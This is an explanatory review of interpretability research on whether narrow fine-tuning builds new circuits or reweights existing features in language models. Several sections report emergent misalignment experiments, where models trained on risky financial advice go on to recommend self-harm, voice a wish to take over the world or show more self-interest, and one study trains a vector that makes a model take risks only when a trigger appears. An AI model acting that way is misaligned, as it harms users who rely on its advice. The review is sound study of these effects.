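# Does Narrow Fine-Tuning Create New Internal Machinery or Reweight Existing Features?

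## What fine-tuning changes inside a model, and what would count as new

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already been trained on other data, usually a much larger amount. A language model is first pretrained on a very large amount of text, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Most models are then trained again to act as assistants and use a chat format. Anyone who has the resulting weights can train the model further, for example on customer-service transcripts or a few thousand examples of some odd behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning is training on a small dataset whose examples share one subject, format or behaviour. The starting model is the model just before narrow fine-tuning.

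Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Alibaba, on conversations in which the assistant gives risky financial advice. Datasets of this kind tell people to put emergency funds into volatile assets, borrow in order to speculate, or concentrate their savings in high-risk ventures (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, 2026). Training consisted of 337 updates of 16 examples each, or about 5,400 examples seen once. Haseeb and Tahir then gave the model 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. A second language model judged 464 of the 1,344 answers (34.5%) to be coherent and clearly misaligned. Answers of this sort include recommending self-harm and expressing a desire to take over the world (*Activation Oracles*, 2025). Researchers call this spread of misalignment to other subjects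 emergent misalignment.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised a measure of its self-interest by 41 percentage points compared with training on prudent financial advice. On a Qwen model, the rise was 6 points and marginal. Training on prudent advice alone did not move the measure on either model, so the subject of money does not explain the rise.

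Training on a few thousand bad answers about investment changed something in the model that also affects its answers on other topics. Training may have strengthened a tendency the starting model already had, connected that tendency to requests that did not trigger it before, or built something the starting model lacked. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of the model's internal parts.

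### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text. The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the starting model's. The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the starting model's when both run on the same text.

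Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as a set of components that pass information through one shared channel, the residual stream. The stream is a long vector at each token position, and it begins as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple neurons) work on each position separately. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, each with 16 attention heads.

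Components interact only through the residual stream, so the connection between an early component and a later one depends on the weights the first uses to write to the stream and the weights the second uses to read from it. Elhage and colleagues call the product of these two matrices a virtual weight. Virtual weights can link distant layers, and fine-tuning can create or strengthen such a link by changing either matrix.

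A feature is a direction in the activations that carries one identifiable piece of information, such as "this text is about money". A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, measure the influence of one feature on another, for a given prompt, as a product:

influence of *s* on *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

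Fine-tuning can raise this number in two ways. Feature *s* can become more active while the weight stays the same, or the weight can grow while *s* behaves as before. The effect on *t* may be identical, but the first changes how much the model uses a feature, while the second changes what the feature connects to. Measuring either one requires finding the features first, and the tools for that, such as sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, are imperfect.

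### Training methods and experiments

Supervised fine-tuning, which Haseeb and Tahir used, trains a model on finished answers, and each update shifts the weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a single score, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on written bad advice, and they trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and code. Both models became broadly misaligned. A single score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues concluded that generalized misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents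 it. This inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether training also had to make new connections to reach that representation.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts how the weights may change. It freezes each original matrix W and learns an addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix and a rank of 32, B and A together hold 128,000 numbers, compared with 4 million in W. Haseeb and Tahir used rank 32 on the attention and MLP matrices. Every original weight in their financial-advice model is therefore intact, but the model runs on the sum of W and a scaled BA.

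Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with a larger Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. They ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on random web text, averaged the difference in their activations at the first few tokens, and added a multiple of that average to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model talked about high-growth stocks.

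Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the same component's output with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" a more likely completion, the component carries information about the landmark. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, disabling one of them changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. Path patching tests a single connection by letting the replacement affect only one chosen later component.

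The two runs can also come from two models given the same text. Haseeb and Tahir selected five attention heads in the financial-advice model and, as it wrote its answers, replaced their outputs with those of the same heads in the starting model. On nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. Replacing random heads from the same layers left it at 55.3% on average. The test is small, but the gap is wide, and it traces much of the behaviour to the output of these five heads. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning changed the heads' own weights or only the input they receive from earlier layers, because a head's output depends on both.

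### Four grades of change

Reweighting is the mildest change. An existing feature becomes stronger or weaker, or activates more or less often, but the same kinds of input still activate it and the same later components still use it. To demonstrate reweighting, a researcher would find the feature in both models, check that its inputs and outputs match, and show that restoring its old level removes the new behaviour.

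Rewiring connects existing features or components to new inputs or new outputs. The evidence for it is a connection between two ends that exist in both models, where the connection carries an effect in the fine-tuned model and little or none in the starting model. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic are a good example because researchers know which features they use. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that had learned addition then learned subtraction, which needs the same set of frequencies in a different combination. A network trained from scratch took 1,410 passes through the data to learn subtraction. One that had learned addition with a concentrated circuit took 640, but one whose addition circuit was spread out took 1,540, so having the right features does not guarantee that training can recombine them quickly.

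The border between reweighting and rewiring is blurred. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised model in which the features are frozen and fine-tuning changes behaviour only by adjusting the final matrix that turns them into token probabilities. Scaling links that were already strong is naturally called reweighting, while giving weight to links that were near zero is rewiring, but nobody has a principled threshold for how close to zero a link must have been.

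A new feature is a direction that carries information the starting model did not represent. To show that a feature is new, a researcher must find that the direction tracks this information and affects the output in the fine-tuned model, and that a thorough search of the starting model fails to recover the same information. It is hard to establish that the information is absent from a large model, but in small models this can be done mathematically. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a neuron for a feature unseen in pretraining while the old features stay intact. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the input dimension, while learning the whole network from scratch needs a number that also grows with the number of features, so the old features help even when fine-tuning adds a new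 one.

A new computation is a function of the input that no part of the starting model computed. Suppose a model has features for "the user asks about money" and "the message mentions Tuesday", and after training some neuron fires only when both hold. If nothing in the starting model responded to the combination, the function is new. To show this, one would vary the two conditions separately and together in both models, then disable the neuron to check that the behaviour depends on it. A new computation can occur without a new feature, since the neuron could write its result onto a direction the model already used for something like "give reckless advice".

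A real fine-tune can fit more than one grade, for example when more of the model carries out an unchanged function. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, those heads alone recovered 88% and 89% of the full model's accuracy. Searching the arithmetic models from scratch turned up circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original circuit, and the added heads did the same jobs as the original ones.

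### An example with three axes

In a simple example, a layer's activations have only three dimensions, along axes *a*, *b* and *c*. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which is the identity in the starting model, so every input comes out unchanged. Axis *a* represents "the user wants advice" and *b* represents "the speaker is reckless". Axis *c* is unused, meaning that no input has a component along it. Fine-tuning then adds 0.5 to one entry of W.

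| What input *a* now does | Output for the input (1, 0, 0) | Kind of change | Rank of weight difference | Norm | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes more *a* | (1.5, 0, 0) | reweighting | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| also writes *b* | (1, 0.5, 0) | rewiring | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| also writes *c* | (1, 0, 0.5) | a new direction | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. All three changes have the same rank, norm and number of nonzero entries, so we can't use these statistics to distinguish them. But their consequences differ a good deal. In the second case, later components receive a recklessness signal with every request for advice, on any subject. In the third, behaviour doesn't change unless some later component reads *c*.

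In this example, the position of the changed entry would settle the question, but only because the axes are labeled. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Rotating this example by 45 degrees in the plane of *a* and *b* turns the single 0.5 of the first case into four entries of 0.25. The rotation preserves the rank and the norm but changes the number of nonzero entries.

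The third case is also not a new feature as defined above, because axis *c*, though now in use, only carries a copy of what *a* already carried. For a stronger case, let inputs *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, and let training add a neuron that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and writes the result to *c*. The result is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The starting layer could form only weighted sums, and no weighted sum of *a* and *b*, with or without a constant, produces that pattern. So the neuron performs a new computation, and *c* now carries something that no direction carried before.

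### New relative to what

Whether a vector counts as new depends on the list of directions used to describe it. Suppose the starting model had also used the direction *d* = (1, 1, 1) for some third piece of information. Then *c* equals *d* − *a* − *b*, and one could report that the "new" direction consists entirely of existing features. That would be true but uninformative about the model, because any three independent directions can be combined to make any vector in three dimensions. Such combinations are even easier to find in large models. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, while the residual stream of a large model has at most tens of thousands of dimensions. Allowing only a few features in each sum makes the claim harder to meet, but the answer still depends on the dictionary. One could also make the opposite mistake and call the output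 (1, 0, 0.5) a single new direction, when it is the old direction *a* plus a little of *c*.

It is more useful to ask whether the starting model represented the information and whether it used it. A simple readout trained on the starting model's activations can test whether the information was represented. Testing whether the model used it requires an intervention, and interventions can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing activations along a direction can alter behaviour through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

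Suppose that in the three-axis example, *a* differs between two prompts but no later component reads it, while *c* is zero on both prompts but a later component would respond to it. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *a* causally disconnected and one like *c* dormant. Patching along the diagonal between them, (1, 0, 1)/√2, from a prompt where *a* is 1 into a prompt where *a* is 0 adds (0.5, 0, 0.5) to the activation. This raises *c* to 0.5, and the later component responds. The diagonal then looks like the place where the model stores and uses the information, even though the model never used it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits an instance from a real language model, in which patching along one such direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer produced no cut (−8% on the same measure). Similarly, a successful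 steering experiment on a starting model shows that later components can respond to a direction, but not whether the model ever wrote to it.

Patching can also miss mechanisms that are present. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one place at a time misses in an idealised class of models. When the output depends on two interacting places through polynomials up to the third degree, 30% of the dimensions of possible behaviour are undetectable under the simplest kind of connection. With five places, the share rises to 71.4%. Any claim that fine-tuning created something new needs evidence that the starting model lacked it, and a negative result from patching alone is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

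When fine-tuning starts from a chat-trained model, a feature found to be "already there" may date from pretraining or from chat training. Haseeb and Tahir began with a chat-trained model, and Minder and colleagues worked mainly with chat models. Wang and colleagues began with the post-trained GPT-4o, although they built their feature dictionary from pretraining text.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance with "I think the answer is B". Most raw pretrained models do this in plain text. In chat format they seldom answer correctly, so they have few correct answers to abandon. After training on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, the raw Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.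 Resetting eight attention heads to their outputs on the hint-free prompt reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers. Copying the raw model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into a chat-trained model barely changed how often it abandoned correct answers, so those weights don't explain the difference between the two models. A plain-text test finds the behavior in the raw model, but a comparison only in chat format would suggest that chat training had created it.

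## The view that fine-tuning reuses what the model already has

Pretraining exposes a language model to trillions of tokens of proofs, code, stories, arguments and bad advice. People who hold the reuse view think that a model trained on all this already has the parts for almost any behaviour a small dataset could teach, so fine-tuning mostly changes which parts run and how strongly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this view. After training on only 1,000 worked solutions, its model reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview. The paper attributes this to the examples teaching the model to "format its existing reasoning ability into an explicit chain of thought". The idea resembles the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis from LIMA, a 2023 paper in which 1,000 examples were enough to align a model with users' preferences. If the view is right, pretraining limits what any later training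 can achieve.

Gradient descent gives some reason to expect reuse. Suppose a piece of information *x* passes through two weights, *u* and then *w*, so that the output is *wux*. The gradient for *u* is proportional to *w*, and the gradient for *w* is proportional to *ux*. If the model already computes *ux* as a strong feature, *w* gets a large gradient from the first example. If both weights are close to zero, so are both gradients, and the new pathway grows slowly at first. A short fine-tune at a low learning rate may end before the pathway has grown. This argument is about speed, so it predicts reuse only where the model already has something useful and training stops early.

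### Wrappers around old capabilities

Researchers can more easily tell what fine-tuning added when they also control the pretraining. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. Tags in front of each string specified a task, such as counting how often one letter occurs. In pretraining, the letter to count was *a* at least half the time. Fine-tuning then trained the models to count only *b*. The researchers varied the share of pretraining counting examples that used *b*, from 0.1% to 30%. In some of the fine-tuning data, they also planted a shortcut by giving each string exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a*s as before and adding one.

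By their definition, a model has a capability if a linear readout from one of its layers gives the right result for every input of the relevant kind. During fine-tuning, the model may then learn a function *g* of that result. For the shortcut, *g* is "add one". They call the components that carry out *g* a wrapper, because the old capability still runs underneath.

To find the wrapper, the researchers searched for neurons whose removal would restore the old task. In models with very little practice on *b*, fine-tuned at the lower of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored accurate counting of *a*s but reduced accuracy on *b*s. In most conditions, linear probes on each block's output recovered the number of *a*s about as well as in the pretrained model. The researchers also retrained models on the old task after 10,000 updates of fine-tuning to count *b*. Models with a fair amount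 of earlier practice on *b* recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 updates, while those with almost no practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned *b* in pretraining and then had to learn *a* took 4,500 updates and needed the higher learning rate. The old capability therefore returned much faster than new learning in some models, but only moderately faster in others.

The models with very little pretraining on counting *b* are the hardest case for the reuse view. They learned the shortcut when every fine-tuning example contained it, and failed on strings without it, but they learned to count *b* properly when the shortcut was unreliable and the learning rate was higher. They may have reused much of the machinery for counting *a*, which would make this rewiring, but "add one" cannot describe the change. Little pretraining on *b* and the higher learning rate also made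 the count of *a*s begin to be harder to recover with probes. The two fine-tuning learning rates were a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining average, so the finding that fine-tuning leaves old capabilities intact was shown only at low learning rates.

Jain and colleagues repeated the relearning test on small language models that write children's stories. They first trained the models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them to produce twists again. After one of the deletion methods, 12% of stories had a twist, and 30 updates of retraining raised this to 56%. A control model, pretrained on stories without twists, also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 updates and 44% after 300, before catching up by 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on only 16 stories. The control still makes this better evidence than fast relearning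 alone, because it shows how quickly a model that lacked the skill learns it.

### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues studied the question in a full-size language model, using entity tracking. They told the model which of seven objects was in each of seven labelled boxes, then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B got 66% right, compared with 14% for guessing among the objects. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, an unrelated task, got 82%.

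The 72 attention heads of the original circuit fall into four groups. One group collects information about the structure of each statement, and another detects the position of the statement about the box in question. A third group carries that position to the end of the prompt, where the last group uses it to retrieve the object's name. To confirm that the signal is a position, Prakash and colleagues patched it in from a prompt with other boxes and objects. When the correct answer to the other prompt was its third object, the model named the third object of its own prompt. The heads did the same jobs in all the fine-tuned versions. In the two arithmetic models, the original 72 heads alone outperformed the whole of Llama-7B.

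To locate the source of the improvement, they introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They saved the output of one group of heads in an arithmetic model, then substituted it for the output of the same heads in Llama-7B on the same prompt. Replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. Replacing the output of the heads that carry the position also raised it substantially.

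The second result is more informative. The fetching heads are the last step and write almost directly to the output, so overwriting them imports the arithmetic model's answer regardless of how that model computed it. An imported position, however, helps only if Llama-7B's own fetching heads can use it. They were able to, so the two models still encode positions in much the same way.

This experiment was limited in what it could detect. The patched heads came from the larger circuits of the arithmetic models, so the original 72 need not account for the whole gain. Every circuit also kept all the MLP layers, so a new computation inside them would have gone unnoticed. Box tracking is a side effect of the arithmetic training, so a test of it would miss anything new that the training built for arithmetic itself. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied one task and three fine-tunes, and that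 more cases are needed to show whether the pattern is typical.

### One vector in place of a fine-tune

If fine-tuning only turns up something the model already has, a simpler change should produce the same behaviour, namely adding a fixed vector to the activations without changing any weights. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried this on cases where a model applies something that its fine-tuning data only implied. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied GPT-4o.) One dataset gave the distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities, and the model then had to name the city and answer questions about it. Another gave inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, which the model then had to describe. A third consistently rewarded the risky choice, or the safe one, without labelling it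 as such.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with a rank-64 LoRA on one MLP matrix in a single layer. To get the vector that the adapter adds at each token, they subtracted the MLP's output without the adapter from its output with it. They collected 20 of these vectors from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair among the 40 had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter used essentially one direction, although its rank allowed up to 64.

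They extracted a single vector from these differences in two ways. One took the first principal component, the direction that best accounts for the spread of the vectors. The other scaled each vector to unit length and averaged them. In both cases, they used the adapter's average output along the chosen direction to set the vector's length. On the function task, adding this vector to the starting model matched the adapter in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well. The similarities are absolute values, so they don't rule out the adapter adding the vector strongly at one token and subtracting it at another. A constant vector can't do that, so some loss is to be expected.

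Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks, but Wang, Engels and colleagues helped by choosing where to add them. They added the city and function vectors only at the tokens of the code name, so the experimenters supplied the condition "when the text mentions City 12345". The comparison also favours simple solutions because the fine-tunes that succeeded on the city and function tests were already confined to one layer. LoRA on all layers achieved almost nothing on those tests.

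Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the starting model already represents the concept, such as risk or a particular city, that many circuits use this representation, and that training finds a vector pointing towards it. This would explain why the behaviour spreads so far beyond the training data. OpenAI's account of emergent misalignment through persona features is similar. The output tokens most aligned with a vector extracted from a safety-trained adapter included words for "reduce" and "cautious" in several languages, which gives this view some direct support, but the vector for Tokyo matched nothing recognisable.

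In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that can describe behaviour they learned in fine-tuning, although no training example described it. One model learned to take risky gambles and another to write insecure code. Others played a game in which the player manipulates someone into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The table gives the percentage of the models' answers about their own behaviour that counted as self-aware.

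| Behaviour | LoRA, rank 32, all layers | LoRA, rank 1, one layer | Vector extracted from rank-1 LoRA | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky gambles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 82 | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 72 | 66 | 64 | 66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 68 | 56 | 53 | 61 |

The close match between the last three columns is not very surprising, because a rank-1 adapter is already nearly a steering vector. It adds *B*(*Ax*), where *Ax* is a single number and *B* is a fixed vector, so the experiment mainly shows that variation in *Ax* matters little. The rank-64 result from Wang, Engels and colleagues is stronger evidence because that adapter was not restricted to one direction. In this experiment, the fairer comparison is with the rank-32 column, where there is a gap in the word game, the most complicated behaviour.

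The vectors probably don't activate a general capacity for self-knowledge. In a model trained on both tasks separately, the vectors for risk and for insecure code had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and using one in place of the other gave self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Many of the test questions ask for a single word, such as "risk" or "safety", so a vector that makes risk-related words more likely would be enough to pass them, even if the model had no representation of its own habits.

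### Added vectors and mathematical reasoning

Mathematical reasoning is a harder test, since a solution can take many steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze everything else. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers written in a prescribed box. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors add roughly 130,000 parameters, an increase of about 0.0016%. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

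| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The vectors achieved between 88% and all of the gain from full training. In the first three models, LoRA closed most of the remaining gap, leaving 1 to 2.5 points. On harder competition problems, LoRA closed less of the gap for the raw Llama model, which finished 5.3 points behind full training with vectors and 3.1 points behind with LoRA. Full training isn't a reliable upper limit in these runs, since the vectors beat it by 7 points on the competition problems in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues say they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

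Two of the untrained models scored near zero, which suggests that they were failing to box their answers and that much of the improvement came from learning to do so. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, gives more evidence of this kind. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling its answers, averaged 14.3% across six maths benchmarks. Full training raised this to 43.8%, vectors at all layers to 42.9%, and a single vector at the last layer to 29.4%. Since no layer comes after the last one, that vector can only make some output tokens more likely than others. Its main effect was to make answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the start of the untrained model's answers, without any vector, produced about three quarters of that vector's gain.

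The sampling method also accounts for much of the gain. The untrained model scored 24.8% when it took the most probable token at each step. The same change raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 11.7% to 21.5%, while full training reached only 26.4%. Changing the opening word or the decoding rule doesn't alter the weights, so these gains must come from abilities the models already had.

Individual vectors in the middle layers did better, reaching about 40%. The effect of an early vector arrives at later layers nearly at right angles to the vectors trained there, so the vectors don't seem to amplify a single "reasoning" feature at different depths. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues conclude that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms.

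Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the trained part almost to nothing. Their method adds the following term to a weight matrix *W*:

*U* Σ (*v*₁*P*₁ + *v*₂*P*₂ + …) *V*ᵀ

Here *U*, Σ and *V* describe the two strongest input and output directions of *W*, the *P*s are fixed random matrices, and training changes only the numbers *v*. The update to each matrix can therefore only recombine these directions. Reinforcement learning with 13 such numbers, shared across the network, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

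Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, which is very little room for a new method of doing arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already stores the knowledge and only has to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They also list a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from other work, which is 12 points above the baseline they use to calculate the 15-point gain. If an unchanged model's score can differ that much between evaluations, some of the gain may come from a change in format. The result also varies between models. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

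### What a constant vector can do

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge that inferring reuse from their results depends on the "working assumption" that a steering vector can amplify existing features but cannot create new ones. This assumption is false as a general claim.

A neuron that outputs max(0, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, adds *a* and *b*. If a constant vector added earlier in the network lowers the neuron's total input by 1, the neuron computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) instead, even though no weight has changed. This is the same function used earlier as an example of a new computation.

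More generally, let *f* be everything the network does after the point where the vector *v* enters, and *h* the activation at that point. For a small *v*,

*f*(*h* + *v*) ≈ *f*(*h*) + *J*(*h*)*v*

where *J*(*h*) is the matrix of *f*'s slopes at *h*. The vector is constant but *J*(*h*) depends on the input, so the effect does as well. A larger vector can push neurons across their thresholds. Then the approximation fails, and the later layers may compute something quite different from before.

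A constant vector can also act through attention. Leaving normalisation aside, a head's attention to an earlier token *j* depends on the product *q* · *k*ⱼ, where *q* is the current token's query and *k*ⱼ is the earlier token's key. The vector shifts *q* by some constant δ and so adds δ · *k*ⱼ to the score, which is large only for tokens whose keys point along δ. Wang, Engels and colleagues may have found an example. They trained a vector to make the model take risks only if the prompt contained a trigger. The vector was always present at the last token, yet the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the training format. When they restored the original queries at all layers, the trigger stopped working. They tentatively suggest that the trigger's tokens already carried some information pointing towards risk, and that the vector made the last token attend to them. If so,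 one constant vector connected a trigger to a behaviour, which is rewiring in the sense used here.

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies feedforward networks whose weights are random and frozen. Training adjusts only the biases, the constants added to the inputs of the hidden neurons. The paper proves that if the hidden layers are wide enough, such networks can approximate essentially any function with high probability. A random network has no skills to reuse, so success with trained constants does not prove that a skill was there beforehand. The theorem is only weak evidence about what happens in practice, since the necessary width may be enormous and one vector per layer gives much less control than a separate bias for every neuron. But it does weaken one argument for reuse. Morris and colleagues found that larger models need fewer trained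 numbers, which could be because larger models know more or because they have more components for a few constants to select from.

A trained vector also doesn't have to lie along a feature that the model uses. For the function task, Wang, Engels and colleagues computed the obvious candidate for such a feature, which is the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its code name. This vector also worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low similarity to it, and those trained with different random seeds had low similarity to each other. Evidently, many directions lead to the same behaviour. At most one of them can be the model's usual direction for the concept, and some may act through pathways that ordinary text never activates, as Makelov and colleagues showed for patching.

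### How much of this supports reuse

The evidence therefore varies in strength. The strongest is the opening word that makes the untrained model solve more problems, because it shows that the model could already solve them. The 208-bit result comes next, because so little information can only select from what is readily available in the model. Success with a vector per layer is weaker evidence, since it is compatible with reweighting, rewiring and perhaps even some new computation in later layers. It does show that a change as small as adding a constant vector at each layer is enough to produce the new behaviour, which may matter more to someone worried about how easily training can change a model. But a small change producing a behaviour doesn't establish that the model already had it, although much of the literature treats it as if it did.

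Two checks would help tell them apart. The first is to see whether activations on ordinary text move along the vector when the concept comes up. A related approach steers the starting model with features from a crosscoder, a tool that learns one list of features for two models. The second is to train a vector in a model whose pretraining left out the relevant material, as Jain and colleagues left out plot twists. If the vector worked there too, its success elsewhere would be weak evidence of reuse.

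Moving vectors between related models gives partial evidence for reuse. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues found that vectors trained on the raw Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its chat version 94% of the gain from the chat version's own vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74% from raw to chat and 28% from chat to raw. When a transfer works, the parts of the model that respond to the vector must have survived chat training, as the reuse view predicts. Most of the transfers they tried gave some gain, but vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the chat version worse than using no vectors. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, likewise found that a direction that controls cognitive biases in a chat model does not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason. A failed transfer is hard to interpret because the feature may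 still exist along a different direction.

The accuracy gaps that vectors leave aren't a simple measure of new machinery either. LoRA's contribution, *BAx*, depends on the input and recovers most of the missing accuracy, which shows that training benefits from acting differently on different inputs. It could do so in different ways that accuracy figures can't distinguish. It might only add the same vector where it helps. In Llama, starting the answer with "Step" sometimes worked better than the last-layer vector that promotes the same word, probably because the vector kept acting after the first token. Or the input-dependent part could connect an existing feature to a new use, as *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) proposes for backtracking, the habit of abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another.

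In most of the cases, the model also had something to reuse. Gemma had been trained on text about Tokyo and about risk, and the Qwen and Llama models on a great deal of school mathematics. Theory has had a similar focus. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* points out that earlier analyses of fine-tuning dealt largely with how it preserves and reuses pretrained features. The letter-counting and plot-twist experiments came closest to giving the models nothing to reuse, and the models still learned with enough updates and a high enough learning rate.

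## The view that fine-tuning can build new features and computations

Pretraining builds every feature and circuit in a model from random weights. Fine-tuning uses the same learning algorithm, so nothing in principle prevents it from building more. People who hold this view accept that fine-tuning often reuses existing features. The defensible version of the view is that fine-tuning builds something new when the training data require it, the starting model lacks it, and training lasts long enough.

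The earlier example with two weights, where the output is *wux*, shows why all three conditions matter. If *x* is 1 and raising the output keeps reducing the error at a constant rate, each weight grows at a rate equal to the size of the other. If both weights start at 0.001, their product reaches 1 after 6.9 units of time. If *u* starts at 1, because the model already computes the feature, and *w* starts at 0, the product reaches 1 after 0.7 units. Building the feature here takes about ten times as long as connecting an existing one, but it still happens, and starting weights a thousand times smaller would only double the time. The weights grow only while some error remains, so a new pathway stays tiny if an existing one removes the error first.

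Researchers who hold this view make fairly modest claims. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, arguing that reinforcement learning can teach language models "genuinely new skills". But they define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by combining capabilities the model already has. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the two Wang groups above, write in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that new circuits emerge, and explain them as reorganised connections. Neither group says that a short fine-tune usually builds machinery from nothing.

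### Changed circuits for arithmetic

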